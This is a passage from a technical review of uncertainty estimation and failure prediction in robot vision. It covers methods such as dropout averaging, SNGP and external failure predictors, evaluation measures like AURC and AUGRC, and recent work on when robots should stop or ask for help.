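The second row is a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-likelihoods. Assigning equal probability to all 51 classes would score 0.020. The ordinary network was right more than half the time but scored only 0.035, because when it was wrong it often gave the true class almost no probability. Averaging reduced this overconfidence considerably. It improved the ranking of unfamiliar objects much more than the ranking of mistakes on familiar ones.

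However, the ordinary network had neither the three extra layers nor the dropout training, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

### One network with and without averaging

Neither Oxford paper compared the same trained classifier with and without averaging. Feng and colleagues did so in a second experiment, on 30 kinds of industrial part that have little texture and look alike. They trained a network with dropout, then compared a single pass with dropout off to an average over many passes with dropout on.

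On four test scenes, the single pass classified 58.5% of the parts correctly and the average 60.4%. The group then combined each version with a conditional random field, a model that labels all the objects in a scene together, and used a list of the parts expected in each scene. This raised accuracy to 68.6% for the single pass and 76.2% for the average, widening the gap between them from about two percentage points to almost eight.

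A likely reason is that context can correct a doubtful label more easily than a confident one. Weak evidence is enough if the classifier gives the wrong part a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.4, but much stronger evidence is needed if the wrong part gets 0.99. The learned weights fit this explanation. The classifier's output had less weight than the context with the single pass (4.9 against 6.1) and more with the average (8.1 against 6.6).

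This result is better evidence for averaging than the Oxford comparisons, since the trained weights and software were the same, but it depended on a reliable parts list. Context did not improve the results on the household objects, where the group used how-to articles to estimate which objects occur together.

Feng and colleagues also reversed the Oxford approach to labelling, in which a person labelled the windows that Triebel's earlier software was most uncertain about. The new system labelled images itself when it was confident and then trained on those labels, so a confident mistake became a wrong training example. The ordinary ResNet50 produced about 1,000 labels, of which 93% were right. The Bayesian network produced about 1,600, of which 96% were right, so it added about 600 labels without increasing the number of wrong ones (roughly 65, compared with 70 for the ResNet50).

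A network trained only on synthetic images of the industrial parts was 34.9% accurate. The next table shows the results after the group retrained it on real images.

| Labels by hand | Without automatic labels | With automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.5% |
| About 300 | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| About 900 | 68.1% | 72.5% |
| About 30,000 | 72.8% | not tested |

Adding the automatic labels to 900 hand labels nearly closed the gap to a network trained on 30,000. Adding them to 300 hand labels improved the result by less than one percentage point. The group did not retrain a network on the ordinary ResNet50's automatic labels, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from better uncertainty estimates.

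### Confidence that grows with distance

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data in almost every direction.

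Their proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input that moves far enough in a fixed direction enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the scores of two classes generally grows in proportion to distance. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit, the more probable class has a probability of 0.73 when the gap is 1, 0.993 eight units farther on, and 0.99995 ten units beyond that.

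A linear SVM behaves this way, and recalibration does not remove the problem. Dividing all the scores by a constant only means that an input must be farther away to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues also point out that refusing to answer below a confidence threshold cannot catch these inputs.

They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up squared exponential kernels centred on the training examples. For *K* classes, every class probability is within *ε* of 1/*K* once the distance *r* to the nearest training example satisfies

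$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here *γ* is 1/(2ℓ²) for a kernel with length scale ℓ, and *α* measures how much the weights of different classes differ. With two classes, *α* = 10 and *ε* = 0.05, the distance is about three length scales. Beyond that distance, both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A Gaussian process classifier with the same kernel behaves the same way. The guarantee holds because the network has no constant term, whereas an SVM with this kernel does.

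Hein and colleagues wrote that a classifier should "know when it does not know", a phrase close to the title of the first Oxford paper, but they did not cite the Oxford work. Their theorem is about inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values, like the Oxford features, have a minimum and a maximum, so images can only be a limited distance from that data. The theorem therefore does not directly prove that a network will be confident about an unfamiliar photograph, although they could use the same technique to construct confident mistakes.

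They addressed this by training networks on noise images as well as real ones and penalising any confidence about the noise. This reduced the networks' confidence on both noise and unrelated photographs. Radial basis functions come with a guarantee of low confidence far from the training data, and they regarded finding a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

### Putting a Gaussian process on top

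Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, tried to give a neural network the distance behaviour of a Gaussian process. They justified this goal with a worst-case argument instead of referring to robots. Training data contain no information about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, so the safest prediction assumes that those labels could be anything. If *q* is the probability that an input is familiar, the best prediction under this assumption is

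$$p(y \mid x) = q\,p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose a network gives a 0.98 probability that a sign is a stop sign, but the chance that the sign is of a familiar kind is only 0.3. If there are two classes and an unfamiliar sign is equally likely to be in either, the prediction should be 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.64. The network therefore needs a way to estimate how far an input is from its training data.

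The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes a neural network in two ways. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses a squared exponential kernel, so uncertainty grows with distance between the features that the earlier layers compute. It also tries to make those layers give different images different features, so that the distances are meaningful.

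For the second change, SNGP relies on residual layers, each of which adds a correction *g*(*x*) to its input *x*. If the correction changes by at most *a* times as much as the input does, with *a* no greater than 1, then after *n* layers the distance between the features of two images satisfies

$$(1-a)^n\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+a)^n\,\|x-x'\|$$

Spectral normalization limits *a*. At every training step, it estimates how much each weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs, and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a set limit.

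The guarantee weakens quickly as layers are added. With *a* = 0.5 and ten layers, two images at a distance of 1 could have features anywhere between 0.001 and 58 apart. If *a* = 1, the lower limit is zero, so the formula no longer guarantees any separation.

Liu and colleagues tested each change separately on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured how well each network's uncertainty identified images from two other collections, one of house numbers and one of photographs (CIFAR-10). The scores are areas under a precision–recall curve, with a maximum of 1.

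| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.8% | 0.882 | 0.745 | 5.2 |
| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | 79.6% | 0.832 | 0.757 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 80.2% | 0.888 | 0.780 | 42.1 |
| Spectral normalization only | 79.9% | 0.879 | 0.745 | 6.2 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 79.2% | 0.876 | 0.746 | 6.8 |
| SNGP | 79.9% | 0.923 | 0.801 | 6.9 |

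Neither change helped alone, but together they gave the best scores on both collections. That is good evidence that a distance-sensitive last layer is useful only if the features preserve distance. SNGP took a third longer than the ordinary network, while dropout sampling and the ensemble took eight or nine times as long, which is a serious drawback for a moving robot.

Averaging also has limits. On house numbers, the ensemble was barely better than the ordinary network, and dropout sampling was worse. Liu and colleagues explain that each network in an ensemble still bases its confidence on distance from a decision boundary. The Gaussian process classifier with a linear kernel has the same weakness.

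### When unfamiliar images get familiar features

The Gaussian process layer receives only the features, so it cannot tell an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the earlier layers give both the same features, a problem called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary ways of training a network together with a Gaussian process encourage feature collapse.

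Such training maximises an approximation to the marginal likelihood, which the Oxford group used to choose kernel settings. One term penalises the determinant of the covariance matrix of the training data. For two images with similarity *k*, the determinant is 1 − *k*², which falls from 0.98 when *k* is 0.14 to 0.02 when *k* is 0.99. Making features more similar therefore reduces the penalty. The Oxford software could adjust only the kernel's settings, but a deep network can also change the features. The objective does not prevent the network from mapping unfamiliar images to the same features.

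Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of networks trained on CIFAR-10 could be used to separate that dataset's photographs from images of house numbers. One existing method scored 0.498, no better than chance, although it labelled 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the group constrained the network with residual layers and spectral normalization, the score rose to 0.959. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. But the two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

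The group also criticised SNGP, which saves computing time by approximating the Gaussian process with a linear model of 1,024 fixed wave-shaped features. As with any linear model, more training data determine the weights more precisely, which lowers uncertainty everywhere, including where there are no data. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was high after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as low as among the data. The group's own method keeps a small set of representative points, as the informative vector machine did, and its uncertainty in the empty region stayed high. On CIFAR-10, the method needed only ten such points and ran 3% slower than an ordinary network.

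Van Amersfoort and colleagues found another gap in SNGP's distance guarantee. SNGP constrains the convolutional layers but not batch normalization, which rescales features between layers. In trained networks, this rescaling could stretch differences by a factor of up to about 12. The later, longer paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), presents the method as a practical baseline, not as an attempt to approximate the exact Gaussian process more closely.

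Another approach leaves out the Gaussian process and measures how densely the training images fill the region around a new image's features. This resembles the surprise score that Dima and colleagues used on outdoor vehicles in 2004. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes the poor results of earlier density methods partly to feature collapse. It reports that density reliably measures unfamiliarity when the network is trained under the same constraints.

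The Oxford group anticipated part of this problem in 2016, when it questioned distances measured after the kernel's transformation. That worry was unfounded for a squared exponential kernel, but it is justified for a deep network, because training can change the distances between images almost without restriction. Preserving distance does not help with signs that look nearly alike, such as the 70 km/h and lorry signs, because their features also stay close together. Distance from the training data was still an unreliable guide in Li and colleagues' 2025 test with dogs.

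### Predicting failure from the input

In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) trained a separate program, ALERT, to predict from the image alone whether a vision system would fail, instead of using the system's own estimate of its certainty. They drew on biometrics, where software can reject a smudged fingerprint before trying to match it, and did not cite the Oxford papers.

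To train ALERT, a developer runs the vision system on images with known answers and records how accurate it is on each. An SVM then learns to predict that accuracy from general image features such as colour, texture and the arrangement of lines. The SVM's output does not have to be a good probability for the original task, because its training labels are the vision system's successes and failures.

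Zhang and colleagues gave several reasons for predicting failure from the input. The same method works for any vision system, including those that produce no confidence score. The robot can reject a bad image before processing it. And users can train a predictor for the places where they use the system, which its designers may not have foreseen.

Zhang and colleagues argued that information that predicts a system's mistakes cannot always be used to improve the system, because many vision systems do not learn from data. Even when they do, knowing that an answer is wrong may not help much in finding the right one. A program that divides an image into labelled areas has an enormous number of possible outputs, so ruling out one leaves almost all of them open. The paper also argued that ordinary training rewards correct labels, but not confidence that matches whether the labels are correct.

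In tests on tasks such as labelling the parts of a street scene, ALERT predicted the vision system's accuracy better than chance. But when the system had its own confidence score, that score often did better, and adding the two worked better than using either alone. On these tasks, the reasons to ignore the system's own output were therefore generality and speed rather than accuracy.

The result was different for unfamiliar categories. Zhang and colleagues applied classifiers for properties such as "wearing sunglasses" to categories missing from the classifiers' training data. ALERT learned from failures on some of these categories and then predicted failures on others. On most of the four datasets, it clearly outperformed the classifiers' own confidence scores. Here ALERT received only the classifiers' outputs, with no additional visual information, so it must have learned to detect evidence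 of mistakes in those outputs that the confidence scores did not reflect.

### A drone in a forest

*Introspective Perception*, a 2016 paper by Daftry, Zeng and colleagues on failures in robot vision, applied this approach to a flying robot. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University worked on both this project and ALERT. Unlike the ALERT paper, *Introspective Perception* cites the Oxford group and adopts its term "introspection". But Daftry and colleagues rejected the group's method, arguing that reading confidence from a system's output requires a different design for each system and can't be done until the system has run.

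Their drone flew through dense woodland with a single forward-facing camera. Its software estimated the distance to each part of the scene, compared 78 possible paths of five metres each, and chose one. The failure predictor worked alongside this software in four steps:

1. One neural network processes the current image, and another processes the motion between recent frames.
2. A shared layer combines their results into a set of features.
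3. A linear SVM turns these features into a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score exceeds 0.5, the drone stops following its planned path and moves sideways or up and down for three seconds, until the images become more reliable.

The researchers chose these movements because sudden rotation and changes in exposure often disrupt the distance estimates. Moving without rotating gives the camera a different and usually easier view.

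During data collection, the drone also carried a pair of cameras that measured distance by comparing two views. The software evaluated each possible path once with the single camera and once with the pair, and the share of paths on which the two results agreed became the training label for that image. This produced 60,000 labelled images from summer and winter without hand labelling.

With the failure predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres per second, before the pilot had to prevent a crash. It did better than both an earlier control system and the same drone without the predictor, with the largest difference among dense trees.

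This is stronger evidence about behaviour than the Oxford simulation, because a real robot flew and a pilot counted the failures. But only the drone with the predictor had the emergency movements, and pausing to look from another angle may help even at random moments. A comparison with a drone that made the same movements equally often, but at random, would show how much the predictions contributed.

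With three different distance-estimation methods, the predictor also outperformed a confidence measure based on the spread of the distance estimates. For the least accurate method, that measure was hardly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had often found that a system's own confidence worked better than a separate predictor, so the better choice seems to depend on how informative that confidence is.

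### A record of past mistakes

Oxford researchers also turned to external predictors in *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017). Posner co-wrote both this paper and the original ones. *Learn from experience* cites the 2016 article to support the view that a system's own uncertainty is often wrong in practice, particularly on inputs unlike its training data.

Gurău and colleagues had a second reason to predict failures from what had happened at the same place on earlier drives. A warning about the current image comes too late, because people may need 15 seconds to take over a self-driving car and 40 seconds to control it steadily. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 200 metres in 15 seconds.

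Their software counts how often a pedestrian detector was right at each location. After *k* correct results out of *n*, it estimates the chance of success as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight out of ten gives 0.75. A second version counts only earlier images that also look similar, so that estimates for a night drive draw on other night drives. The car needed a laser scanner only during training, to provide the correct answers.

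The group tested this on 60 kilometres of driving in Milton Keynes, recorded over six months. The published figures are enough to calculate how often the detector made at least one error in an image, both overall and in the images where the software let the car drive itself. These are the results for the version that also compares appearance, with equal penalties for both kinds of wrong decision.

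| Pedestrian detector | Images with an error, overall | Share of images driven autonomously | Images with an error while driving autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 43% | 41% | 30% |
| Neural network | 51% | 33% | 43% |

The predictions were useful, but they left many errors, especially with the neural network. They also changed too often to be practical. In one setting with the neural network, the software switched between human and automatic control every metre on average, but a person needs 15 seconds to take over. Gurău and colleagues left this problem for later work.

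The paper does not compare its method with the uncertainty of an introspective classifier. The stated reason is that the Oxford measures apply to one image window at a time, while the new method assesses a whole image before any detection. This difference makes a fair comparison difficult, but without one the paper does not test its reason for preferring an external predictor.

### Errors in the failure predictor

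A second sensor reduces the work of labelling, but it can also be wrong. The neural network in Milton Keynes seemed to make errors in more images than the older SVM, but Gurău and colleagues suspected that it was finding real pedestrians that the laser had missed. A predictor trained on such labels learns to predict detector errors in places where the laser is the one failing. Rabiee and Biswas likewise obtained labels from overlapping sensors, and also from consistency constraints in the robot's data. When two measurements of the same scene disagree, at least one must be wrong, but this check misses errors that both measurements share.

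A more basic problem is that a learned failure predictor can itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues limited their main experiments to familiar but difficult images. The drone's predictor did raise an alarm over open ground, a kind of scene missing from its training data, but the researchers selected this as one of a few interesting examples. Nothing in the predictor's design makes it more likely to raise an alarm as images become less familiar. Feature collapse can also affect a network that predicts failures, just as it affects one that recognises signs. If all the failures in the predictor's training data came from glare and fast rotation, for example, a dirty lens might produce features close to those of a good image, and the predictor would raise no alarm.

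The place-based method is safer at locations with no record, where it treats every possible success rate as equally likely. If the software requires a success rate of at least 0.6, the probability that the detector falls short is then 0.6, and with equal penalties the car hands control to a person. Where it has no data, the method returns to a neutral starting point, as a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel does. But it measures experience by location, so an unfamiliar object on a well-known street does not make it less certain.

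## Which evaluation habits carried over, and which were lost?

The Oxford work also left a set of evaluation habits that researchers could adopt whatever classifier they used. Between them, Grimmett and colleagues and Triebel and colleagues did eight things:

- They checked that classifiers were about equally accurate before comparing their uncertainty.
- They showed the classifiers kinds of object missing from the training data.
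- They plotted how many right and wrong answers a robot would accept at each level of uncertainty.
- They raised the cost of a missed object step by step.
- They compared real classifiers with simulated ideal ones.
- They repeated experiments with resampled data.
- They trained each kind of learner on examples that the other had chosen.
- They named what a robot could do when unsure, such as asking a person.

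Nearly all of these have counterparts in later work, but some of the counterparts developed separately, in machine learning and medical imaging.

### From entropy thresholds to risk and coverage

Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, has its own version of the Oxford plots of accepted answers. For each confidence threshold, researchers calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers accepted}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{answers accepted}}$$

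The risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes, originated outside the Oxford work. Ruggieri and Pugnana credit it to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar curve of accuracy against rejection from 2009.

The Oxford plots compared classifiers at equal entropies, so the results depended partly on how confident each classifier was overall. A risk–coverage curve removes this effect by comparing classifiers when they classify the same share of inputs. However, the usual curve combines missed objects and false alarms, which the Oxford plots kept separate.

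Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve for failure prediction, or failure AUROC. The ROC curve plots the share of errors flagged at each confidence threshold against the share of correct answers flagged. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

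Suppose that three classifiers each give ten answers, ranked from most to least confident. One of them, P, is wrong on its first and last answers. When P accepts only its top answer, its selective risk is 1. With two answers the risk is 1/2, with nine it is 1/9, and with all ten it is 2/10. The average of the ten values, 0.303, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. The failure AUROC compares each of the two errors with each of the eight correct answers. P ranks its last answer below all eight correct ones but its first answer above them, so half of the pairs are in the right order.

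| Classifier | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 |
| Q | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 |
| R | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 |

### Scoring accuracy and ranking together

Failure AUROC can mislead when the methods being compared change the classifier's answers. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors and has a failure AUROC of 0.8, and a new training method adds ten more errors, all less confident than any correct answer. The AUROC rises to about 0.9, although the classifier is now wrong twice as often. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticised misclassification research for comparing such methods by failure AUROC.

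The Oxford group had guarded against the problem by checking accuracy first, but it kept the random forest in the comparison even though the forest missed many pedestrians.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended keeping the network and its training the same where possible, and using AURC to score accuracy and ranking together. Scoring by AURC reversed one published result. ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict the probability of the true class, had beaten dropout sampling on failure AUROC. But dropout also made the network more accurate, and had the better AURC on the CIFAR-100 photographs, 0.067 against 0.073.

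They then compared more than a dozen confidence scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. None of the published methods consistently beat the network's highest class probability, the quantity Chow's rule uses. Entropy had no general advantage over it either.

A monitor that leaves the underlying system unchanged avoids the accuracy problem, because all monitors are then tested on the same errors. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained several monitors to predict when an object detector for driving would miss something, and kept the detector fixed. In *Through the Lens of Doubt*, Miller, Milford and colleagues (2025) proposed three uncertainty measures for robots that recognise places from images. The measures need no training and use the similarity scores of an existing recognition method, so they don't change which place the robot recognises.

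Comparing systems of equal accuracy is useful in an experiment, but a robot's owner might accept lower accuracy in return for better warnings. Grimmett and colleagues made this point about safety-critical tasks. *Going Places* (2025), a review of place recognition, describes a choice between a system that is right 99.9% of the time but never detects its failures and one that is right 99% of the time and detects 99% of its failures. In 10,000 attempts, the first would make ten undetected errors and the second would make one.

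The comparison leaves out false alarms. If the second system also flags 1% of its correct answers, it raises 198 alarms in total. It is then the better choice only if an unnoticed error is more than 22 times as bad as an alarm. If it flags 10% of its correct answers, that factor rises to 121.

### A dispute over confident mistakes

Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later found a fault in the AURC, which Jaeger's earlier paper had recommended. In the example above, R is less accurate than P and ranks its answers worse, yet has a better AURC. P's one very confident error raises its selective risk at every coverage, most of all when P accepts few answers.

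They therefore proposed generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs. This is close to what Grimmett and colleagues had plotted, since they counted accepted mistakes without dividing by the number of accepted answers. If *a* is the accuracy and *A* the failure AUROC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

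Better accuracy or a better ranking always lowers it. P and Q both score 0.100, and R scores 0.165.

Traub and colleagues reused the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues to rank 13 confidence scores on six data sets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the data sets. In one case on CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better result to the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, largely because a few of the other method's 446 failures had high confidence. The images in those few failures were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may have penalised that method for errors in the data.

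For a robot, though, extra weight on confident mistakes may be an advantage. Suppose that asking a person carries a penalty of 1, accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of *C*, and each robot uses its best threshold. When *C* is 3, the robot with P accepts nine answers and has a total penalty of 4, while the robot with Q has a total of 6. When *C* is 20, the robot with P has to ask about everything, for a total of 10, while the robot with Q accepts its first four answers and again has a total of 6. The totals are equal when *C* is 5. P and Q have the same AUGRC, and Q has the better AURC whatever the value of *C*, so only comparing the totals over a range of *C* shows when each is better.

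This is a reason to keep the Oxford habit of varying the cost. Traub and colleagues partly address it by suggesting that researchers calculate the area over only part of the curve when the rest is irrelevant to their application.

The formula also gives exact reference values, which replace the simulated reference classifiers. AUGRC is half the error rate if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and half the square of the error rate if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every correct one. At the 25% error rate of the Oxford simulation, these values are 0.125 and 0.031. The simple version of the "uniform" classifier scores 0.125. The simple version of the "optimal" classifier scores 0.063, twice the best possible value, because its confidence does not indicate which of its uncertain answers are wrong.

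### Unseen classes and smaller changes

Research on out-of-distribution detection tests whether a classifier's confidence can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which the Oxford road sign experiment had not measured.

Jaeger and colleagues objected that these benchmarks do not measure failure, because they reward a method for flagging unusual images even if the classifier labels them correctly, and for accepting familiar images even if it labels them wrongly. The Oxford test did not have this problem with its new signs, because every label the classifier could give them was wrong.

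They also found that researchers usually tested either on familiar data or on entirely new classes, and neglected the changes in between, such as blurred images or a new variety of a known class. The table shows why this matters, using results from their own experiments. It compares two confidence scores for a vision transformer, a type of neural network, trained on CIFAR-100. The scores are the highest class probability and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

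| Test images | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from TinyImagenet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 and TinyImagenet would choose the distance, even though it is worse for mistakes on familiar classes and much worse for new varieties of those classes. Grimmett and colleagues had tested on both unseen classes and ordinary mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues in effect ask for both tests again, on more data sets and with the intermediate changes added.

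*FailBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell from a recording if a robot completed its task. Most of its data sets came from projects that were not about failure detection, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising how one group produced its failures. Existing detectors were unreliable outside the settings where their developers had evaluated them. They did well when success depended on which object had moved, but no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 (guessing gives 0.50) on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact.

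Keser and Knoll mention changing conditions as a major cause of detection failures. But they trained and tested each monitor on different parts of the same data set, so their results do not show how a monitor would perform in another city or with another camera.

### Calibration as a separate test

Failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend on how confidence scores rank the answers, not on the scores' values, so none of them would reveal the overconfidence that Grimmett and colleagues found in SVMs and LogitBoost.

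Researchers now usually measure calibration separately, with calibration error. Jaeger and colleagues recommended treating calibration as a task of its own. They also measured it for confidence scores that are not probabilities, such as Mahalanobis distance, by first converting the scores to probabilities with Platt scaling. After conversion, several of these scores were about as well calibrated as the network's own probabilities.

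The 2016 Oxford article did not include a ranking measure, but such a measure alone would not be enough for a robot that calculates its threshold from the costs.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a fault similar to the one in the Oxford group's SVMs. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the vision transformer's software rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erased the differences between them. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the accuracy. In both cases a numerical detail affected only the most confident answers, so it could not show up in precision and recall at the usual threshold.

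### Repeated runs and stronger baselines

The Oxford group's forty repetitions of its road sign test mostly reused the same few signs, which limited what they could show about others.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors for LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from a car's cameras. They counted a video frame as a failure if the average lane error was more than half a metre. To estimate how much their results could vary, they resampled the test data 2,000 times, keeping related frames together. They also trained the monitors with five different random starts.

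They mainly asked whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal signals. A monitor with that access had a failure AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only the finished map, including the lane shapes and the network's confidence in them, scored 0.825. Adding the internal signals to the map-based monitor changed its AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. The group found the same pattern for VAD, a network that plans a car's path, where a monitor using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924 and one using internal signals scored 0.868.

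Measuring VAD's failures by the error in its planned path favored the monitor that had access to that path, so Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with failures that depended on other information, such as how close the car came to other road users. Internal signals still added no clear benefit.

Advani and colleagues' design resembles the Oxford cross-over experiment, in which two learners swapped training examples, but they kept the learner and the test data the same and changed only the information the learner received. Most failure monitors do not choose their own training examples, so the Oxford experiment has few direct uses outside active learning.

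Keser and Knoll's results also show the need for a strong baseline. They argue that a detector's confidence scores are often unreliable, so their monitor combines signals from several internal layers. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, a monitor that used only confidence scores had a higher AUROC than both earlier methods based on a single internal layer. With one of the two detectors, this confidence-only monitor scored 0.798 and the new monitor scored 0.805. They report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether a gap this small would persist. A baseline that also used the positions and sizes of the detected objects might have closed the gap.

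### What the robot does after an alarm

A monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss more failures at the threshold a robot uses. On the KITTI driving images, Keser and Knoll's monitor had the highest AUROC with one detector, at 0.912 against 0.891 for a simpler method. At the chosen thresholds, however, it failed to flag 21% of the frames with missed objects, compared with 6% for the simpler method. Which one is safer depends on the consequences of false alarms and on how the car responds to an alarm.

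Some recent robotics papers include these costs. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If *p* is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right and *c* the cost of a question, the paper's example gives

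$$\text{cost of acting} = 11 - 10p, \qquad \text{cost of asking} = c + 3 - 1.5p$$

The robot should therefore ask when *p* is below (8 − *c*)/8.5. If the person were always right, the loss from asking would be *c* + 1 and the threshold would be 1 − *c*/10, as in Chow's rule.

| Cost of a question | Ask if *p* is below | Threshold if the person is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
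| 6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 10 | never ask | never ask |

The Oxford papers treated asking a person as a safe fallback. In this paper, an unreliable answer makes asking less worthwhile, and a robot that asks equally often regardless of the cost makes poor decisions. The paper measures this as regret, the robot's actual cost minus that of the best fixed policy. That policy serves as a reference, much like the Oxford group's simulated "optimal" classifier.

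In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) went further by testing what would have happened after an alarm. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The software saved the full simulation state at regular intervals, then returned to each saved moment and tried different responses, for a total of 128,340 runs.

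The robot's chance of recovery depended heavily on the responses available to it. One network failed 66 tasks under altered conditions. By a cautious estimate, 14 of these included a moment when continuing would still have succeeded at least half the time. When the robot could also pause, draw back and try again, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

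They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if its only response is to stop and start again. Suppose that 10% of attempts fail, that stopping a failing attempt early saves half the cost of a restart, and that a needless stop costs 1.5 restarts once the robot has repeated its work. Even a monitor that catches every failure then breaks even only if its false alarm rate *f* satisfies

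$$0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.9 \times f \times 1.5$$

so *f* is about 3.7%. In the simulations, even an idealised detector that noticed every failure at once could afford a rate of at most about 3.3%. One real monitor that the group had tuned for a rate of 5% made the robot worse off than if it had never intervened.

The group then compared this test of cost with standard measures of detection and timing. The real monitors passed the standard measures in 61 of 75 cases, but passed the cost test in none of 15 cases.

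This result depends on failures doing little harm. Every failed attempt in the simulations ran out of time, so stopping early saved only the remaining steps. If stopping instead prevented damage equivalent to ten restarts, the robot in the example could interrupt 74% of its successful attempts without a net loss. A monitor that is useless for stacking blocks could therefore be valuable in a car, where Grimmett and colleagues set the penalty for missing an object as high as 10 million.

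In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot carried out a packing task 40 times and responded to alarms with planned recovery movements. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, but with only 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. That is higher than was acceptable for the simulated robot arms, though the acceptable rate could be higher for this packing task because a planned recovery may be less disruptive than a full restart.

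### Seven recent papers

The next table lists the early habits that these recent papers clearly follow. It does not show how common each habit is, because the sample is small and not random, and a paper may also follow habits not listed for it.

| Paper | Subject | Early habits |
|---|---|---|
| Keser and Knoll | Missed objects in driving images | Same detector errors for every monitor |
| Advani and colleagues | Errors in lane maps and driving plans | Same errors for every monitor, rejection curves, resampling and repeated training |
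| Miller and colleagues | Place recognition | Same recognised places for every uncertainty measure |
| *FailBench* | Judging whether a robot succeeded | Tests in unfamiliar settings |
| *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* | Acting or asking after a failure | A range of costs, an ideal reference, a named action |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Simulated robot arms | Counted costs, an ideal reference, altered conditions, a tested action |
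| *RoboMonitor* | Sorting and packing | An action tested on a real robot |

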